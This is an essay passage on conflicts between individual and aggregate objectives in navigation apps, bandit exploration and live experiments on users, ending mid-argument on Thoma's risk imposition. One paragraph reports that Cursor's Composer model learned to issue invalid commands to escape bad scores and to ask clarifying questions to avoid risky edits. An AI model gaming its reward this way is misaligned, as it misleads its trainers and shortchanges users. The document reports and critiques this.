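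If drivers in the bypass network take turns, each using the slow road one day in three, everyone averages 36.7 minutes instead of 40. This doesn't help somebody who is passing through once or who has a train to catch on a bypass day. Drivers also still have a reason to cheat, because taking the faster road on a bypass day saves 20 minutes.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the total travel time at the user equilibrium divided by the total at the system optimum. It is 60/45, or 4/3, in Pigou's network and about 1.09 in the bypass network. The computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that it never exceeds 4/3 when every road's travel time is linear in its traffic, meaning t(x) = a + bx with a and b not negative. This bound holds for networks of any size and layout, and Pigou's two-road network reaches it.

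A short proof uses x for the traffic on a road at the user equilibrium and y for the traffic on the same road at the system optimum. Suppose the travel times stayed frozen at their equilibrium values. Every driver is already on a quickest route at those times, so moving drivers to their system-optimum routes could not lower the total. Summed over all roads,

Σ x·t(x) ≤ Σ y·t(x)

In reality the move changes each road's time from t(x) to t(y). On any one road, the difference this makes is at most

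y·(t(x) − t(y)) = b·y·(x − y) ≤ b·x²/4 ≤ ¼·x·t(x)

because y·(x − y) is largest when y is half of x. Putting the lines together, the equilibrium total is no more than the optimal total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total. Rearranging gives the ratio of 4/3.

On roads with linear delays, purely individual guidance makes the average trip at most a third longer than the optimum. Real delays rise more steeply as a road fills up, and traffic engineers often model them with a fourth power. If Pigou's narrow road took 60x⁴ minutes, everyone would still travel for 60 minutes at equilibrium, but the optimal average would fall to about 28 minutes and the price of anarchy would be about 2.15. The price of anarchy grows without limit as the power increases.

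### Small detours bring most of the gain

An app can count a fraction of the delay a driver causes others, rather than none or all of it. Suppose it does this when it scores the narrow road in Pigou's network, and drivers follow its advice.

| Fraction of others' delay counted | Share on the narrow road | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60.0 min |
| 0.1 | 91% | 55.0 min |
| 0.25 | 80% | 50.4 min |
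| 0.5 | 67% | 46.7 min |
| 1 | 50% | 45.0 min |

Counting half the delay achieves almost nine tenths of the possible saving. The earliest diversions save the most time overall because the road is most crowded then. In the bypass network, the first driver to leave the town road loses 10 minutes and saves the others a total of 30. Once a third of the drivers have left, the next one to leave loses 20 minutes and saves the others a total of only 20.

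In 2016, Çolak, Lima and González found a similar pattern in simulations of real cities. *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* modelled a central routing scheme that gave varying weight to delays for other drivers, and found that a moderate weight was enough for significant collective time savings. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Cooperative Route Planning Could Make Driving Slightly Less Terrible For Everyone*, the researchers reconstructed morning commutes in Boston, the San Francisco Bay Area, Rio de Janeiro, Lisbon and Porto from billions of anonymised phone location records, then compared self-interested routes with coordinated ones.

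Up to 30% of the time lost to congestion came from drivers each picking their own quickest route. For a 30-minute commute that includes 10 minutes of congestion delay, that is up to 3 minutes.

One of their routes ran from downtown San Francisco to the airport. The direct road took 20 minutes, the fully social route took 25, and a route that gave other drivers a weight of 0.1 took 22. If enough people accepted the two-minute detour, the average trip would be two minutes shorter. A small fraction of drivers would lose 5 to 7 minutes, most would save a few, and some would save more than 10. Çolak and his co-authors conceded that most drivers would not notice the saving even in the best case. The simulated commuters also followed the routes they were given, but real commuters may not.

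### When everyone follows individual advice

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) found in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* that popular navigation apps spread traffic out only up to a point, even though they can show drivers roads they did not know. They requested routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom, and fed them into a traffic simulator for Florence, Milan and Rome. They raised the share of drivers following an app from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random errors to mimic imperfect knowledge of the city.

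As more drivers followed the app, the number of road segments in use rose very slightly until somewhere between a quarter and a half of drivers were following it, then fell. When all drivers followed the app, the number was 12–14% lower in Florence, 10–14% lower in Rome and 4–7% lower in Milan than with no app.

The effect on carbon dioxide emissions in heavy traffic depended on the city. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions per vehicle by 19–22% when all drivers used them. In Rome, emissions were lowest when between 20% and 70% of drivers used navigation, depending on the service. Above certain rates of use, four of the six services produced higher emissions than no navigation, by up to 9.1% for Bing Maps. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that this is because the apps sent traffic onto major roads with spare capacity in Milan, but onto roads that were already full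 in Rome.

TomTom's eco-routing, which weighs fuel use against time on each trip, followed the same trend as the others. Choosing a cleaner route for each driver therefore did not produce the cleanest traffic overall. Optimizing each trip separately can fail to achieve a public good even when that good is the goal, because the emissions from one trip depend on other drivers' trips.

Two choices in the study limit what it can show about actual apps. Cornacchia and colleagues assumed that the services optimise each request separately, because the algorithms are secret. They also requested routes for future dates, so the recommendations reflected typical traffic and could not adapt to jams that the simulated drivers caused. Live data may reduce the concentration. But *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (Bagabaldo, Gan and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation in which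 drivers could change route during the trip, and traffic flowed best when only 30–60% of drivers did so.

An aggregate objective can help only where there are decent alternative roads. In a city with one good road across the river, a route planner would recommend the same bridge under either objective. *A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks* (2025) compared 56 cities and found that their potential for spreading traffic over alternative routes varies widely.

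### Google's ten-city experiment

Google has tested an aggregate objective on real drivers, and the results appeared in the journal *Nature Cities*. In *The power of collaboration*, Arora and Kreidieh (2026), software engineers at Google Research, call the experiment the first large-scale, real-world study of using navigation platforms to improve traffic.

Google picked roughly 100 regularly congested road segments in each of ten major US cities. It then changed the Google Maps algorithm to raise the "perceived cost" of any trip through those segments. Suppose the highway takes 24 minutes and a back route takes 25. Adding a 2-minute penalty to the highway makes the algorithm score it as 26 and recommend the back route. The penalty works like a toll that exists only inside the algorithm. The change affected trips that had an alternative of similar length on similar types of road, and under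 2% of observed trips received a different recommendation.

The experiment ran for six months, and each city alternated daily between the modified and the ordinary algorithm, which researchers call a switchback design. *Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion* (2023) explains why this design suits services whose users affect one another. If Google had rerouted a random half of the drivers on the same day, the other half would also have had clearer roads, and comparing the two halves would have understated the benefit. Switching the whole city at once avoids this problem.

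Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted segments. Across all affected segments, including those that took on extra traffic, they rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. Fuel consumption per unit of distance on the targeted segments fell by 0.5% to 1%. In Atlanta, traffic moved from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the city, each of which absorbed a small increase. The speed gain varied from about 0.5% in some cities to 4.6% in Los Angeles, according to *Google Maps laat bewust níét de snelste route zien*, an article on the Dutch technology site iPhoned.

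Arora and Kreidieh report results for roads. They give no figure for the time that rerouted drivers lost or gained, saying only that the alternatives had "similar travel times", and they do not mention whether anyone told those drivers. In an opinion piece for the conservative site RedState, *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*, Smith (2026) puts the loss at about 30 seconds a trip and maintains that no driver was told. Port, in *Google'i eksperiment kasvatas suurlinnades liikluskiirust paar protsenti*, a commentary for Estonia's public broadcaster, also describes the drivers as unaware. iPhoned, relaying enquiries by the San Francisco news site SFGate, reported more cautiously that it remained unclear whether drivers had been informed and that Google would not say whether local authorities knew.

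If 30 seconds is right, the aggregate case for the experiment is easy to make. When 2% of trips lose 30 seconds each, total travel time still falls if the other 98% save an average of more than about 0.61 seconds each.

Arora and Kreidieh write that such coordination can bring gains that "benefit all road users". That may be true over several months, since someone rerouted on Tuesday may drive through a relieved bottleneck on Thursday. It is doubtful for the rerouted trip itself, because a driver sent around a bottleneck does not benefit from faster traffic inside it. If the ordinary algorithm was right about which route was quicker, that driver's trip probably took slightly longer than on a control day, as on the bypass. To settle the matter, Google would need to publish travel times for drivers as well as for roads. An individual driver would struggle to detect such a small loss without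 recording many trips.

The results also do not scale linearly. iPhoned points out that if too many drivers leave a busy road, it becomes the quicker option again and they return. Port raises the harder problem that a large and lasting improvement would tempt more people to drive. The new traffic would fill the space the diverted drivers had freed, so their longer route would have brought no benefit. According to Port, the researchers deliberately kept the changes small for this reason.

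### Paying drivers to cooperate

Cornacchia and colleagues assume that apps optimise individual trips, arguing that apps cannot make drivers follow a route or predict whether they will. Google's experiment shows that a default is enough for small changes. Roepel (2026) notes in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route* that Google Maps users could still pick another route. Few people have much reason to when the two routes are similar in length, but a 20-minute detour would need something stronger than a default.

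A toll can make the socially better route the cheaper one for the driver too. The right toll equals the delay a driver imposes on others, which is x·t′(x) at the system optimum. If we assume for simplicity that everyone values time equally, and measure money in minutes, the toll on Pigou's narrow road is 30 minutes. Using that road then costs 30 minutes of travel plus the 30-minute toll, or 60 in total, the same as the wide road. Drivers no longer gain by switching, so the system optimum becomes an equilibrium.

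Whether a toll helps drivers depends on what happens to the revenue. In the bypass network, the toll on the town road is worth 20 minutes. Counting any toll, every driver's trip takes the equivalent of 50 minutes, up from 40 before the toll. If the city keeps the revenue and spends it elsewhere, every driver is worse off by the equivalent of 10 minutes, even though traffic flows as well as it can. If the city shares the revenue equally among all drivers, each gets back the equivalent of 13.3 minutes, which brings the total down to 36.7, or 3.3 less than before the toll.

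People do not value time equally. A toll lets someone rushing to hospital buy a quicker journey, which a random draw or a rota would not do. But it also sends people with little money onto the slow road, however urgent their trip. Adding up euros across rich and poor has the same problem, because what people will pay depends on their wealth as well as their hurry. An equal refund only partly offsets this.

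Drivers can also be compensated for taking longer routes. IEEE Spectrum suggests a small reduction in road tolls for those who spend extra time on socially optimal routes. It also suggests that self-driving cars could take such routes automatically, because passengers may mind a few extra minutes less than drivers do. Automating the choice secures compliance because no driver can refuse the route, but it makes passengers more dependent on whoever sets the car's objective.

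### Telling drivers different things

An app often has more information about the roads than its users do, and it can use this advantage to make cooperation benefit them. For example, suppose a coast road always takes 60 minutes and a tunnel takes 60x minutes on clear days, where x is the share of drivers who use it. On half of all days, an accident adds 90 minutes to the tunnel, and only the app can tell whether one has happened.

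If the app announces the conditions publicly, all drivers take the tunnel on clear days and the coast road on accident days, and the journey always takes 60 minutes. If it announces nothing, a quarter of the drivers take the tunnel, and the average journey over both kinds of day is again 60 minutes. Every public announcement, however vague, gives the same average here, because all the drivers draw the same conclusion and the resulting congestion removes any advantage.

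Private recommendations do better. On clear days the app sends a random half of the drivers through the tunnel and the rest along the coast. On accident days it sends everyone along the coast. A driver sent through the tunnel knows the day is clear and arrives in 30 minutes. A driver sent along the coast cannot be sure whether there has been an accident. Over two clear days and two accident days, that driver can expect this advice three times, only once on a clear day. Ignoring it and taking the tunnel would take 30 minutes one time in three and 90 minutes otherwise. That averages 70 minutes, compared with 60 on the coast road, so the driver does better to follow the advice.

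Every driver follows the app's advice, even if they know exactly how it works. The average travel time falls to 45 minutes on clear days and stays at 60 on accident days, or 52.5 overall, which is the lowest any routing could achieve. No driver takes longer than 60 minutes. The scheme works only because some drivers don't know the truth, which could have saved them 30 minutes. Providers can use the same method to get people to try untested options.

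The scheme would fail if drivers heard a traffic report on the radio. It also doesn't help in the bypass network, where the app has no information to withhold and a driver sent along the bypass knows that the town road is quicker.

People and software also do not always respond to information as the arithmetic assumes. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), AI agents chose repeatedly between two roads. When they received numerical traffic reports, their average journey settled at 67 to 74 minutes. When they received an advisory that recommended one road but also carried a warning, it settled at 91 to 96 minutes, because most of the agents avoided the recommended road. When the researchers switched from the reports to the advisory, no agent took the recommended road in the next round. When they did the reverse, at least 96% of the agents took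 the road that had been almost empty, and it jammed. People responded to the warning differently, so advice that spreads human drivers well may fail once software picks their routes.

### Competing route providers

Competition between route-guidance providers can make all their customers slower, even though competition usually protects customers. Suppose that several equally large providers, instead of a single app, share the drivers in Pigou's network, and that each minimises the total travel time of its own customers, who follow its advice. Each provider has an aggregate objective, but it leaves out the other providers' customers. A provider with a quarter of the drivers therefore takes into account only a quarter of the delay that each of its customers causes. The average travel time rises from 45 minutes with one provider to 46.7 with two, 50.4 with four and 55 with ten, as in the earlier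 table.

That calculation assumes that customers stay with their provider. Suppose they can switch, and one provider with 20% of the drivers sends them all down the wide road to reduce everyone's average journey time, while its rivals give each driver the quickest route. The average journey falls from 60 minutes to 50.4, but the provider's own customers still take 60 minutes while its rivals' customers take 48. Anyone who compares the apps will switch to a rival, and each switch slows the narrow road further, until every journey takes 60 minutes again.

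Arora and Kreidieh present it as a strength that reduced congestion also benefits people who do not use the app. This also gives a company a reason to hesitate, because its own users take the detours that benefit everyone. A very large provider has less reason to hesitate, since more of the drivers it helps are its customers and fewer have a rival app for comparison. Its size also makes it harder for users to find out that a quicker route existed.

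A city could remove the competitive disadvantage by setting one penalty for each congested segment and requiring all providers to apply it when they score routes. Drivers would then gain nothing by switching apps. The city would also set the weights instead of the companies, and drivers who knew the roads could still ignore the advice.

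## Trying options on some users to learn for others

A route-guidance app can only learn that a side street is quick if somebody drives down it. Slivkins (2021) points out in *Exploration and Persuasion* that people who use recommendation systems both consume information from earlier users and produce it for later ones. For example, a diner picks a restaurant based on other people's reviews and may then review the meal.

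This creates a conflict between individual and aggregate objectives even if the provider can personalise every output and no user interferes with another. Manski's conditions for the two objectives to coincide are not met, because the provider does not yet know how people respond to each option.

### Bandits and regret

Computer scientists study this kind of learning by trial as the multi-armed bandit problem, named for a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payouts. In each round, an algorithm picks one option and observes the reward for that option only. It can exploit, by picking the option that looks best so far, or explore, by picking an option to learn about it. On a platform, each round usually involves a different person.

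Researchers judge bandit algorithms by their regret. If two options have average rewards μ₁ and μ₂, and T users arrive one after another,

regret = T · max(μ₁, μ₂) − expected total reward of all T users

Regret is the gap between what the users got in total and what they would have got if everyone had received the better option from the start. It doesn't show how the loss is distributed among users. A regret of 10 over a thousand users could mean that each lost 0.01, or that ten lost 1 each and the rest lost nothing. Minimising regret is therefore an aggregate objective that gives every user equal weight.

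Slivkins analyses a simple algorithm that switches at random between two options until one can be identified as better with high confidence, then gives that one to everybody. If Δ is the gap between the two averages, the number of users in the comparison grows like 1/Δ², and the total regret, meaning the loss from giving users the worse option, grows like 1/Δ. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of users in the comparison but halves the loss for each, so the total loss doubles. For a given gap, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. A million users lose about twice as much in total as a thousand would, or about 1/500 as much per user. No algorithm that does reasonably well on every such problem can achieve slower than logarithmic growth, so some users always get the worse option while the algorithm learns.

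### One user's loss and a thousand users' gain

Suppose a known option is worth 0.6 to everyone. A new option is worth 0.9 with probability 1/4 and 0.4 otherwise, and a single trial reveals which. Its expected value is

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.525

The first user to try the new option gives up 0.6 for an expected 0.525, an expected loss of 0.075. If the new option turns out to be worth 0.9, every later user switches to it and gains 0.3. If it turns out to be worth 0.4, they stay with the known option and lose nothing. Each later user therefore gains 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 in expectation, and a thousand of them gain an expected 75 in total.

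If nobody tries the new option, the total expected regret across all 1,001 users is about 75. If the first user tries it, the total falls to 0.15, or 0.00015 per person, because that user has a 75% chance of losing 0.2. A company that looked only at this average would see almost no loss, although the first user has a 75% chance of an outcome a third worse than the one they gave up.

A system with an individual objective would give the first user the known option. It would do the same for every later user, because it would never get evidence about the new option. All 1,001 people would get 0.6. The rule protects each user from having to test the new option, but it also prevents them from benefiting from anyone else's test.

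### Persuading users to explore

On many platforms the user makes the final choice, and anyone who knows these numbers will want someone else to go first. The provider could pay the first user slightly more than 0.075, which is tiny compared with a gain of 75. Research on incentivised exploration is about whether a provider can get users to go first without paying them, using only information that users lack.

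In this example, the app cannot persuade the first user to try the new option, because everyone already knows that the familiar one is worth 0.6 and the app has no information that would make the new one look better. Slivkins shows that recommendations can work only if experience with the familiar option sometimes makes the new one look preferable.

Now suppose the familiar option is worth either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal probability, and nobody knows which at first. Its average is still 0.6, and the new option is unchanged. The first user takes the familiar option, and the app records what it was worth. The second user sees only the app's recommendation.

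If the app disclosed the recorded value, the second user would try the new option only when the familiar one was worth 0.4, which happens half the time. The app can raise this share by mixing the two cases. Imagine 22 towns, 11 of which have a familiar option worth 0.4 and 11 of which have one worth 0.8. The app recommends the new option in all of the first 11 and in 5 of the others. A user who gets this recommendation can work out that the familiar option is worth, on average,

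(11 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.8) / 16 = 0.525

This is exactly what the new option is worth, so the user has no reason to refuse. To avoid relying on a tie, the app would recommend it very slightly less often. The app gets people to try the new option in 16 of 22 towns (73%), compared with 50% under full disclosure. Slivkins proves that no other way of wording or timing the message could do better.

The scheme satisfies a condition called incentive compatibility. For every option a that the app might recommend, and every alternative b,

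E[utility of a | the app recommends a] ≥ E[utility of b | the app recommends a]

As with the private advice about the tunnel, this holds even for users who know exactly how the app chooses its recommendations.

*Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) extends the idea to a long sequence of users by hiding one round of exploration among many rounds of exploitation. In Slivkins's version, the app first collects some results for the familiar option. Each later user gets an exploratory recommendation with a small probability ε and the best-looking option otherwise. Users cannot tell which kind of recommendation they received, but they know it is probably the best-looking option.

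The app finds a safe value of ε by averaging the amount by which its data favour the new option over all the cases that might arise, counting the amount as zero whenever the data favour the familiar one. Any ε below a third of this average is safe. In the example, the data favour the new option by 0.125 half the time, so the average is 0.0625 and ε can be just under 1 in 48. At that rate, the chance that none of 200 consecutive users gets the exploratory recommendation is about 1.5%. The rule is much more cautious than the 22-town scheme, but it also works when outcomes are noisy and one trial provides little evidence.

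Publishing all past results would undo this. Once people could see that the familiar option was worth 0.8, nobody would try the new one, despite its one-in-four chance of being worth 0.9. Slivkins proves that under full disclosure, the chance that nobody ever tries the less promising option is at least the initial difference between the two options' expected values. That lower bound is 7.5% here, and the actual chance is 50%.

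### What the secrecy costs the user

Mansour and colleagues see incentive compatibility as a guarantee of fairness, because the experimentation does not lower anyone's expected utility. A user can always ignore the app and choose the option that looked best beforehand.

The guarantee is relative to having no app. Under the 22-town scheme, the second user's expected utility is 0.6, the same as without the app. An app that disclosed the familiar option's value would have given that user 0.6625. Like the drivers on Pigou's wide road, the second user is no worse off than before but could have been better off. On average, this user loses 0.0625 so that other people can get information. The loss falls entirely on those who live in a town where the familiar option is worth 0.8 and who receive the exploratory recommendation. Each of them loses 0.275 in expectation.

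The theory also assumes that users trust the provider to follow its announced policy, that they reason correctly about probabilities, and that they cannot share information with each other. Slivkins acknowledges that real people may dislike being singled out for exploration, or may refuse advice without supporting evidence.

Gathering the first batch of data is also difficult. In *Geometry Meets Incentives*, Schiffer and Sellke (2025) note that a standard bandit algorithm can often keep its recommendations incentive-compatible once it has enough initial data. When options have many features, however, the number of users needed to collect that data can grow exponentially with the number of features. They prove that, under mild conditions on users' initial beliefs, this exponential growth is avoided when the available options form a ball, a round set in which a little new evidence shifts the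 best choice a little. They expect the same for other smooth sets of options but have not proved it. If the options are a few sharply different packages, a little evidence may not change any user's choice.

### When one group's presence harms another

Exploration can also burden one group of users more than another. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two bridges whose travel times are unknown. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the other 5%, most can reach only the bottom bridge, but one in twenty, or one in 400 of all drivers, can use either.

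The app uses a standard "optimistic" algorithm, which scores each option by its average result so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus shrinks as data accumulate, so the algorithm also tries options it has little data on. When everyone uses the app, it quickly collects data about the top bridge, so it sends drivers who can use either bridge over the bottom one to learn more. If only the minority used the app, most of its data would be about the bottom bridge, and it would send the drivers who can use either over the top one.

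The minority would therefore do better without the majority if the top bridge is quicker, and worse if the bottom bridge is quicker. Everyone here wants the same thing and a single policy would be best for all, unlike when a chatbot is trained on pooled preferences. Extra data from the majority can still harm the minority because it changes which option the app tests on them.

Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always match the better of the two results, with and without the majority, because the two situations look almost the same in the data. But the loss in their proof is small. The proof sets the difference between the bridges at 1/√T, which for a million trips is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 2,500 of those trips involve a choice, so the total loss is at most about 2.5. The theorem shows that such harm is possible, but not how large it is on real platforms.

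Concern about who bears the burden of exploration predates this work. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues called the ethical questions urgent because systems that experiment autonomously affect infrastructure that large populations depend on, such as transport.

### When users are varied enough

A "greedy" algorithm never explores on purpose and always gives the current user the option that looks best for them. It therefore avoids exploration's effect on users, which Raghavan and colleagues describe as a burden that future users impose on the present one. It fails in the 0.075 example because all the users are alike.

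Suppose instead that one user in fifty gets only 0.5 from the known option, perhaps because a standard medicine gives them headaches. The new option, at 0.525, is already better for that user, so the greedy algorithm recommends it. The app then learns from the result whether everyone else should switch, without giving anyone an option that looked worse for them.

Raghavan and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that an option's value is a weighted sum of features of the option and the user, that the unknown weights are the same for everyone, and that every feature varies a little at random. If the algorithm also processes new data in batches, greedy choice comes within logarithmic factors of the lowest regret any algorithm could achieve on the same problem. Its regret grows no faster than roughly the cube root of T, and the harm one group's presence can do to another practically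 disappears.

These conditions are hard to meet. One user's result must be informative about other users, and natural variation among users must cover every feature that matters. Drivers who can reach only one bridge, for example, provide no such variation. Still, a provider with millions of varied users should check whether ordinary use already covers an option before deliberately giving it to people for whom it looks worse.

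### Consent, rotation and payment

The main ethical objection to exploration is that the provider puts one person at risk to benefit others, often without asking. Hiding the exploration is a second wrong, because the provider withholds facts that would have changed the person's choice.

One reply is that each person also benefits from other people's exploration. Suppose a hundred people use a service that adds a hundred options like the one in the example, and each person is the first to try one of them. Each person loses an expected 0.075 on that option and gains an expected 0.075 on each of the other 99, for an expected net gain of 7.35. Most people would probably accept that trade. It is much less attractive to someone who uses the service only once, to the first customers of a new service, or to anyone who could be ruined by a single bad result.

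Providers can spread the losses from exploration by recording who has received exploratory outputs and choosing other people next time. They can also reduce the losses by using better algorithms. Slivkins compares algorithms that test each option on a fixed schedule with algorithms that drop an option as soon as it looks bad. In the worst case, regret grows like T^(2/3) for the first kind and √T for the second. For a million users, that is 10,000 versus 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Providers can also limit the loss that any one user may face, but they must specify whether they mean the expected loss or the worst possible loss. A cap of 0.1 on the expected loss would allow the trial of the new option, whose expected loss is 0.075, but the same cap on the worst possible loss would forbid it.

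In the example, the first user could be paid more than their expected loss with only a tiny part of the gain. Mansour and colleagues object that paying participants attracts poorer people in particular, and that money does not fully make up for a bad outcome in a medical trial. Results from volunteers who enjoy trying new things may also not apply to everyone else.

Researchers can partly correct for people who decline. Ngo, Stapleton and colleagues (2021), in *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments*, cite a US job-training programme in which only 60% of the workers assigned to training took it, while about 2% of those not assigned got training anyway. Comparing people who trained with people who didn't would be misleading, since the keenest workers may have signed up. But the assignment itself was random, so researchers can use

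effect of training = difference in average outcome between the assigned and unassigned groups / difference in the share who trained

If the assigned group earned 58 dollars a month more on average, the estimated effect of training would be 58/0.58, or 100 dollars a month. If training helps some people more than others, the estimate applies only to those whose decision to train depended on the assignment. Refusals make the study less precise but not worthless, which weakens the argument that an experiment must be compulsory to be valid.

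### The comparison with clinical trials

Bandit research grew partly out of attempts to design medical trials that would harm fewer patients. Medicine also has rules for the same conflict. Informed consent requires that participants agree after learning what the trial involves and its risks. Equipoise requires that experts be genuinely uncertain which treatment is better.

The 0.075 example fails the test of equipoise because everyone expects the new option to be worse for the first user. If its chance of success were 40% instead of 25%, its expected value would be 0.6, and the first user would lose nothing on average by trying it. Equipoise allows an experiment when individual and aggregate objectives do not conflict. Applying it strictly to the original example would mean giving up an expected gain of 75 to spare one person an expected loss of 0.075, even if that person would happily accept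 a small payment. Consent matters more than equipoise when the stakes are this low. The case for insisting on both is much stronger when a participant could suffer serious harm.

Medical researchers also keep information from participants, though the participants know they are in an experiment. According to Mansour and colleagues, informed consent rules require some disclosure about a trial but, as far as they know, do not require researchers to reveal patients' results while it is running. Doctors and patients who saw early results might switch to the treatment that seemed to be working better, which would spoil the comparison.

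In the theory of incentivised exploration, users know the policy, including how often the app explores. They only need to be unaware of which recommendations are experiments and what the earlier results were. A provider could announce that about one recommendation in fifty tests something new, and the mathematics would still hold. The theory therefore does not justify hiding the fact that experiments take place, although a provider may fear that real users would trust its advice less if they knew.

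### Live experiments on users of AI assistants

Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* argues that social media and, increasingly, generative AI constantly subject people to experiments without the institutional checks that medicine adopted after the abuses of the twentieth century. Google's experiment with rerouted drivers is one case, and there are now others involving AI assistants.

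*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a maker of programming software, trains its coding model Composer on the reactions of live users. Cursor records how people respond to the current version, turns the responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests the new version for obvious faults and releases it. This cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These averages do not show whether some users got a worse assistant.

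Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that an updated model may be worse in unexpected ways, and report two faults in the training. The company originally threw out examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Another flaw in the reward taught it to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, until engineers noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues essentially treat each such failure as a bug report. These reports come from users trying to get their own work done. In return, the users may have a better model within hours, which makes the argument from shared benefit unusually strong in this case. The post does not discuss whether users agree to take part.

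Some users object even to ordinary product tests. In *Please do not A/B test my workflow*, ramoz (2026) complained about silent experiments in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. In the online discussion, one commenter replied that how a test is designed matters more than whether one is run, but that it would be unacceptable to sharply reduce a model's effectiveness for some users. Another objected to testing in general because AI results are already so hard to reproduce. This is a good point, since a programmer who rewrites an instruction and gets a worse answer cannot tell whether the instruction or an experiment caused it. We don't know from the complaint alone how much worse the assistant became, or for how many people.

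Users may also mistake a test for a permanent change. After Anthropic altered its subscription plans in 2026, its head of growth said the change was a test on around 2% of new sign-ups (Fortune, 2026). The test involved the plans on sale, not the model's answers, but customers face the same difficulty with both.

*Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) gives a company's reasons for not asking users for consent. The system it describes learns by trial which responses to suspected abuse work best on social networks. The researchers argue that a consent process would have taken a lot of engineering work, that users might have behaved differently if they knew about the study, and that those who agreed might not have been typical. They rely instead on "proxy consent" from the social networks, much as a university might agree to measurements of its campus network. The concern about altered behaviour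 is reasonable, especially with abusive accounts. But proxy consent is weak protection when the company giving it also wants the results, and ordinary users whom the system wrongly flags have not agreed to take part.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a randomised trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology of whether different kinds of chatbot use affect loneliness and emotional dependence. An ethics board approved the study, and participants gave explicit consent and received $100 each for completing it. A company could run a similar trial on a larger scale by inviting a random sample of its users to try a new version and giving credit to those who accept. It could then measure the effect on those who accepted by comparing invited with uninvited users, as Ngo and colleagues do with recommendations. This comparison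 would not show the effect on people who would always refuse. To learn that, the company would have to experiment on them against their wishes.

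## Taking a risk once or many times

Exploration involves a tradeoff between one user's result and information that will help other users. But individual and aggregate objectives can conflict even when the system has nothing to learn, users do not affect one another, and everyone agrees on which outcomes are better. Uncertainty alone can cause this conflict, because a gamble that a person could sensibly refuse to take once may be worth taking thousands of times for a company.

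The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, traces this conflict to what she calls the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent, such as a self-driving car or a nursing robot, makes decisions on behalf of people, but it is often unclear which people. It may stand in for a "low-level agent", such as an individual user or the person whose job it has taken over, who considers a single choice. Or it may stand in for a "high-level agent", such as a designer or regulator, who sets a policy for how many of these machines act in every similar case.

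### Expected utility and risk aversion

The standard theory of choice under risk tells an agent to pick the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ p(x)·u(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the action leads to outcome x, and u(x) is the utility of that outcome. Someone who is risk neutral about a good, such as money, cares only about its expected amount, while someone risk averse will accept a lower expected amount to avoid the worst outcomes.

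Many people offered a choice between £100 for certain and a 50% chance of £300 would take the £100, even though the gamble is worth £150 on average. Expected utility theory can explain this if each extra pound matters less than the one before. In a seminar talk, Thoma illustrates this with a utility equal to the square root of the money. The certain £100 then has a utility of 10, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √300, or about 8.66.

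Pure risk aversion is caution that remains even if every unit of the good is equally valuable. Expected utility theory rules it out if the utility function u measures how valuable an outcome is. Thoma points out that AI designers usually read u this way. They treat the objective function as u, so the system is risk neutral about whatever the function measures.

### Two cases, once and many times

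In Thoma's first case, an automated rescue centre has one team and two accidents. Sending the team to Accident 1 will certainly save one person. Sending it to Accident 2 has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. A risk-neutral system picks Accident 2, which saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma expects that many human coordinators would pick Accident 1 even with time to think, and she sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

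Now suppose a designer must settle 100 such choices with one rule, and the outcomes are independent. Always picking Accident 1 saves 100 people. Always picking Accident 2 saves 150 on average, and does worse than the safe rule only if 33 or fewer of the 100 rescues succeed. The probability of that is

Σ C(100, k) / 2¹⁰⁰, for k from 0 to 33, ≈ 0.0004

or about 0.04%, well inside the limit of 0.5% that Thoma gives.

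In the second case, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside while another car with two people in it comes up behind in the next lane. Staying in lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. Changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way.

| | Cautious option | Option with the better average |
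|---|---|---|
| Rescue, once | 1 saved for certain | 1.5 saved on average, 50% chance of none |
| Rescue, 100 times | 100 saved | 150 saved on average, 0.04% chance of fewer than 100 |
| Lanes, once | 0.003 deaths on average, at most one | 0.002 deaths on average, at most two |
| Lanes, 100,000 times | 300 deaths on average, 0.14% chance of fewer than 250 | 200 deaths on average, 0.68% chance of more than 250 |

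Thoma puts the chance of fewer than 250 deaths under the cautious rule below 0.1%. The binomial distribution gives about 0.14%, which doesn't affect her argument. If the two rules ran separately, the chance that changing lanes would cause more deaths than staying put would be roughly 1 in 10,000.

Her argument has four premises:

1. The design of an artificial agent should suit the choice as it looks to the party the agent stands in for.
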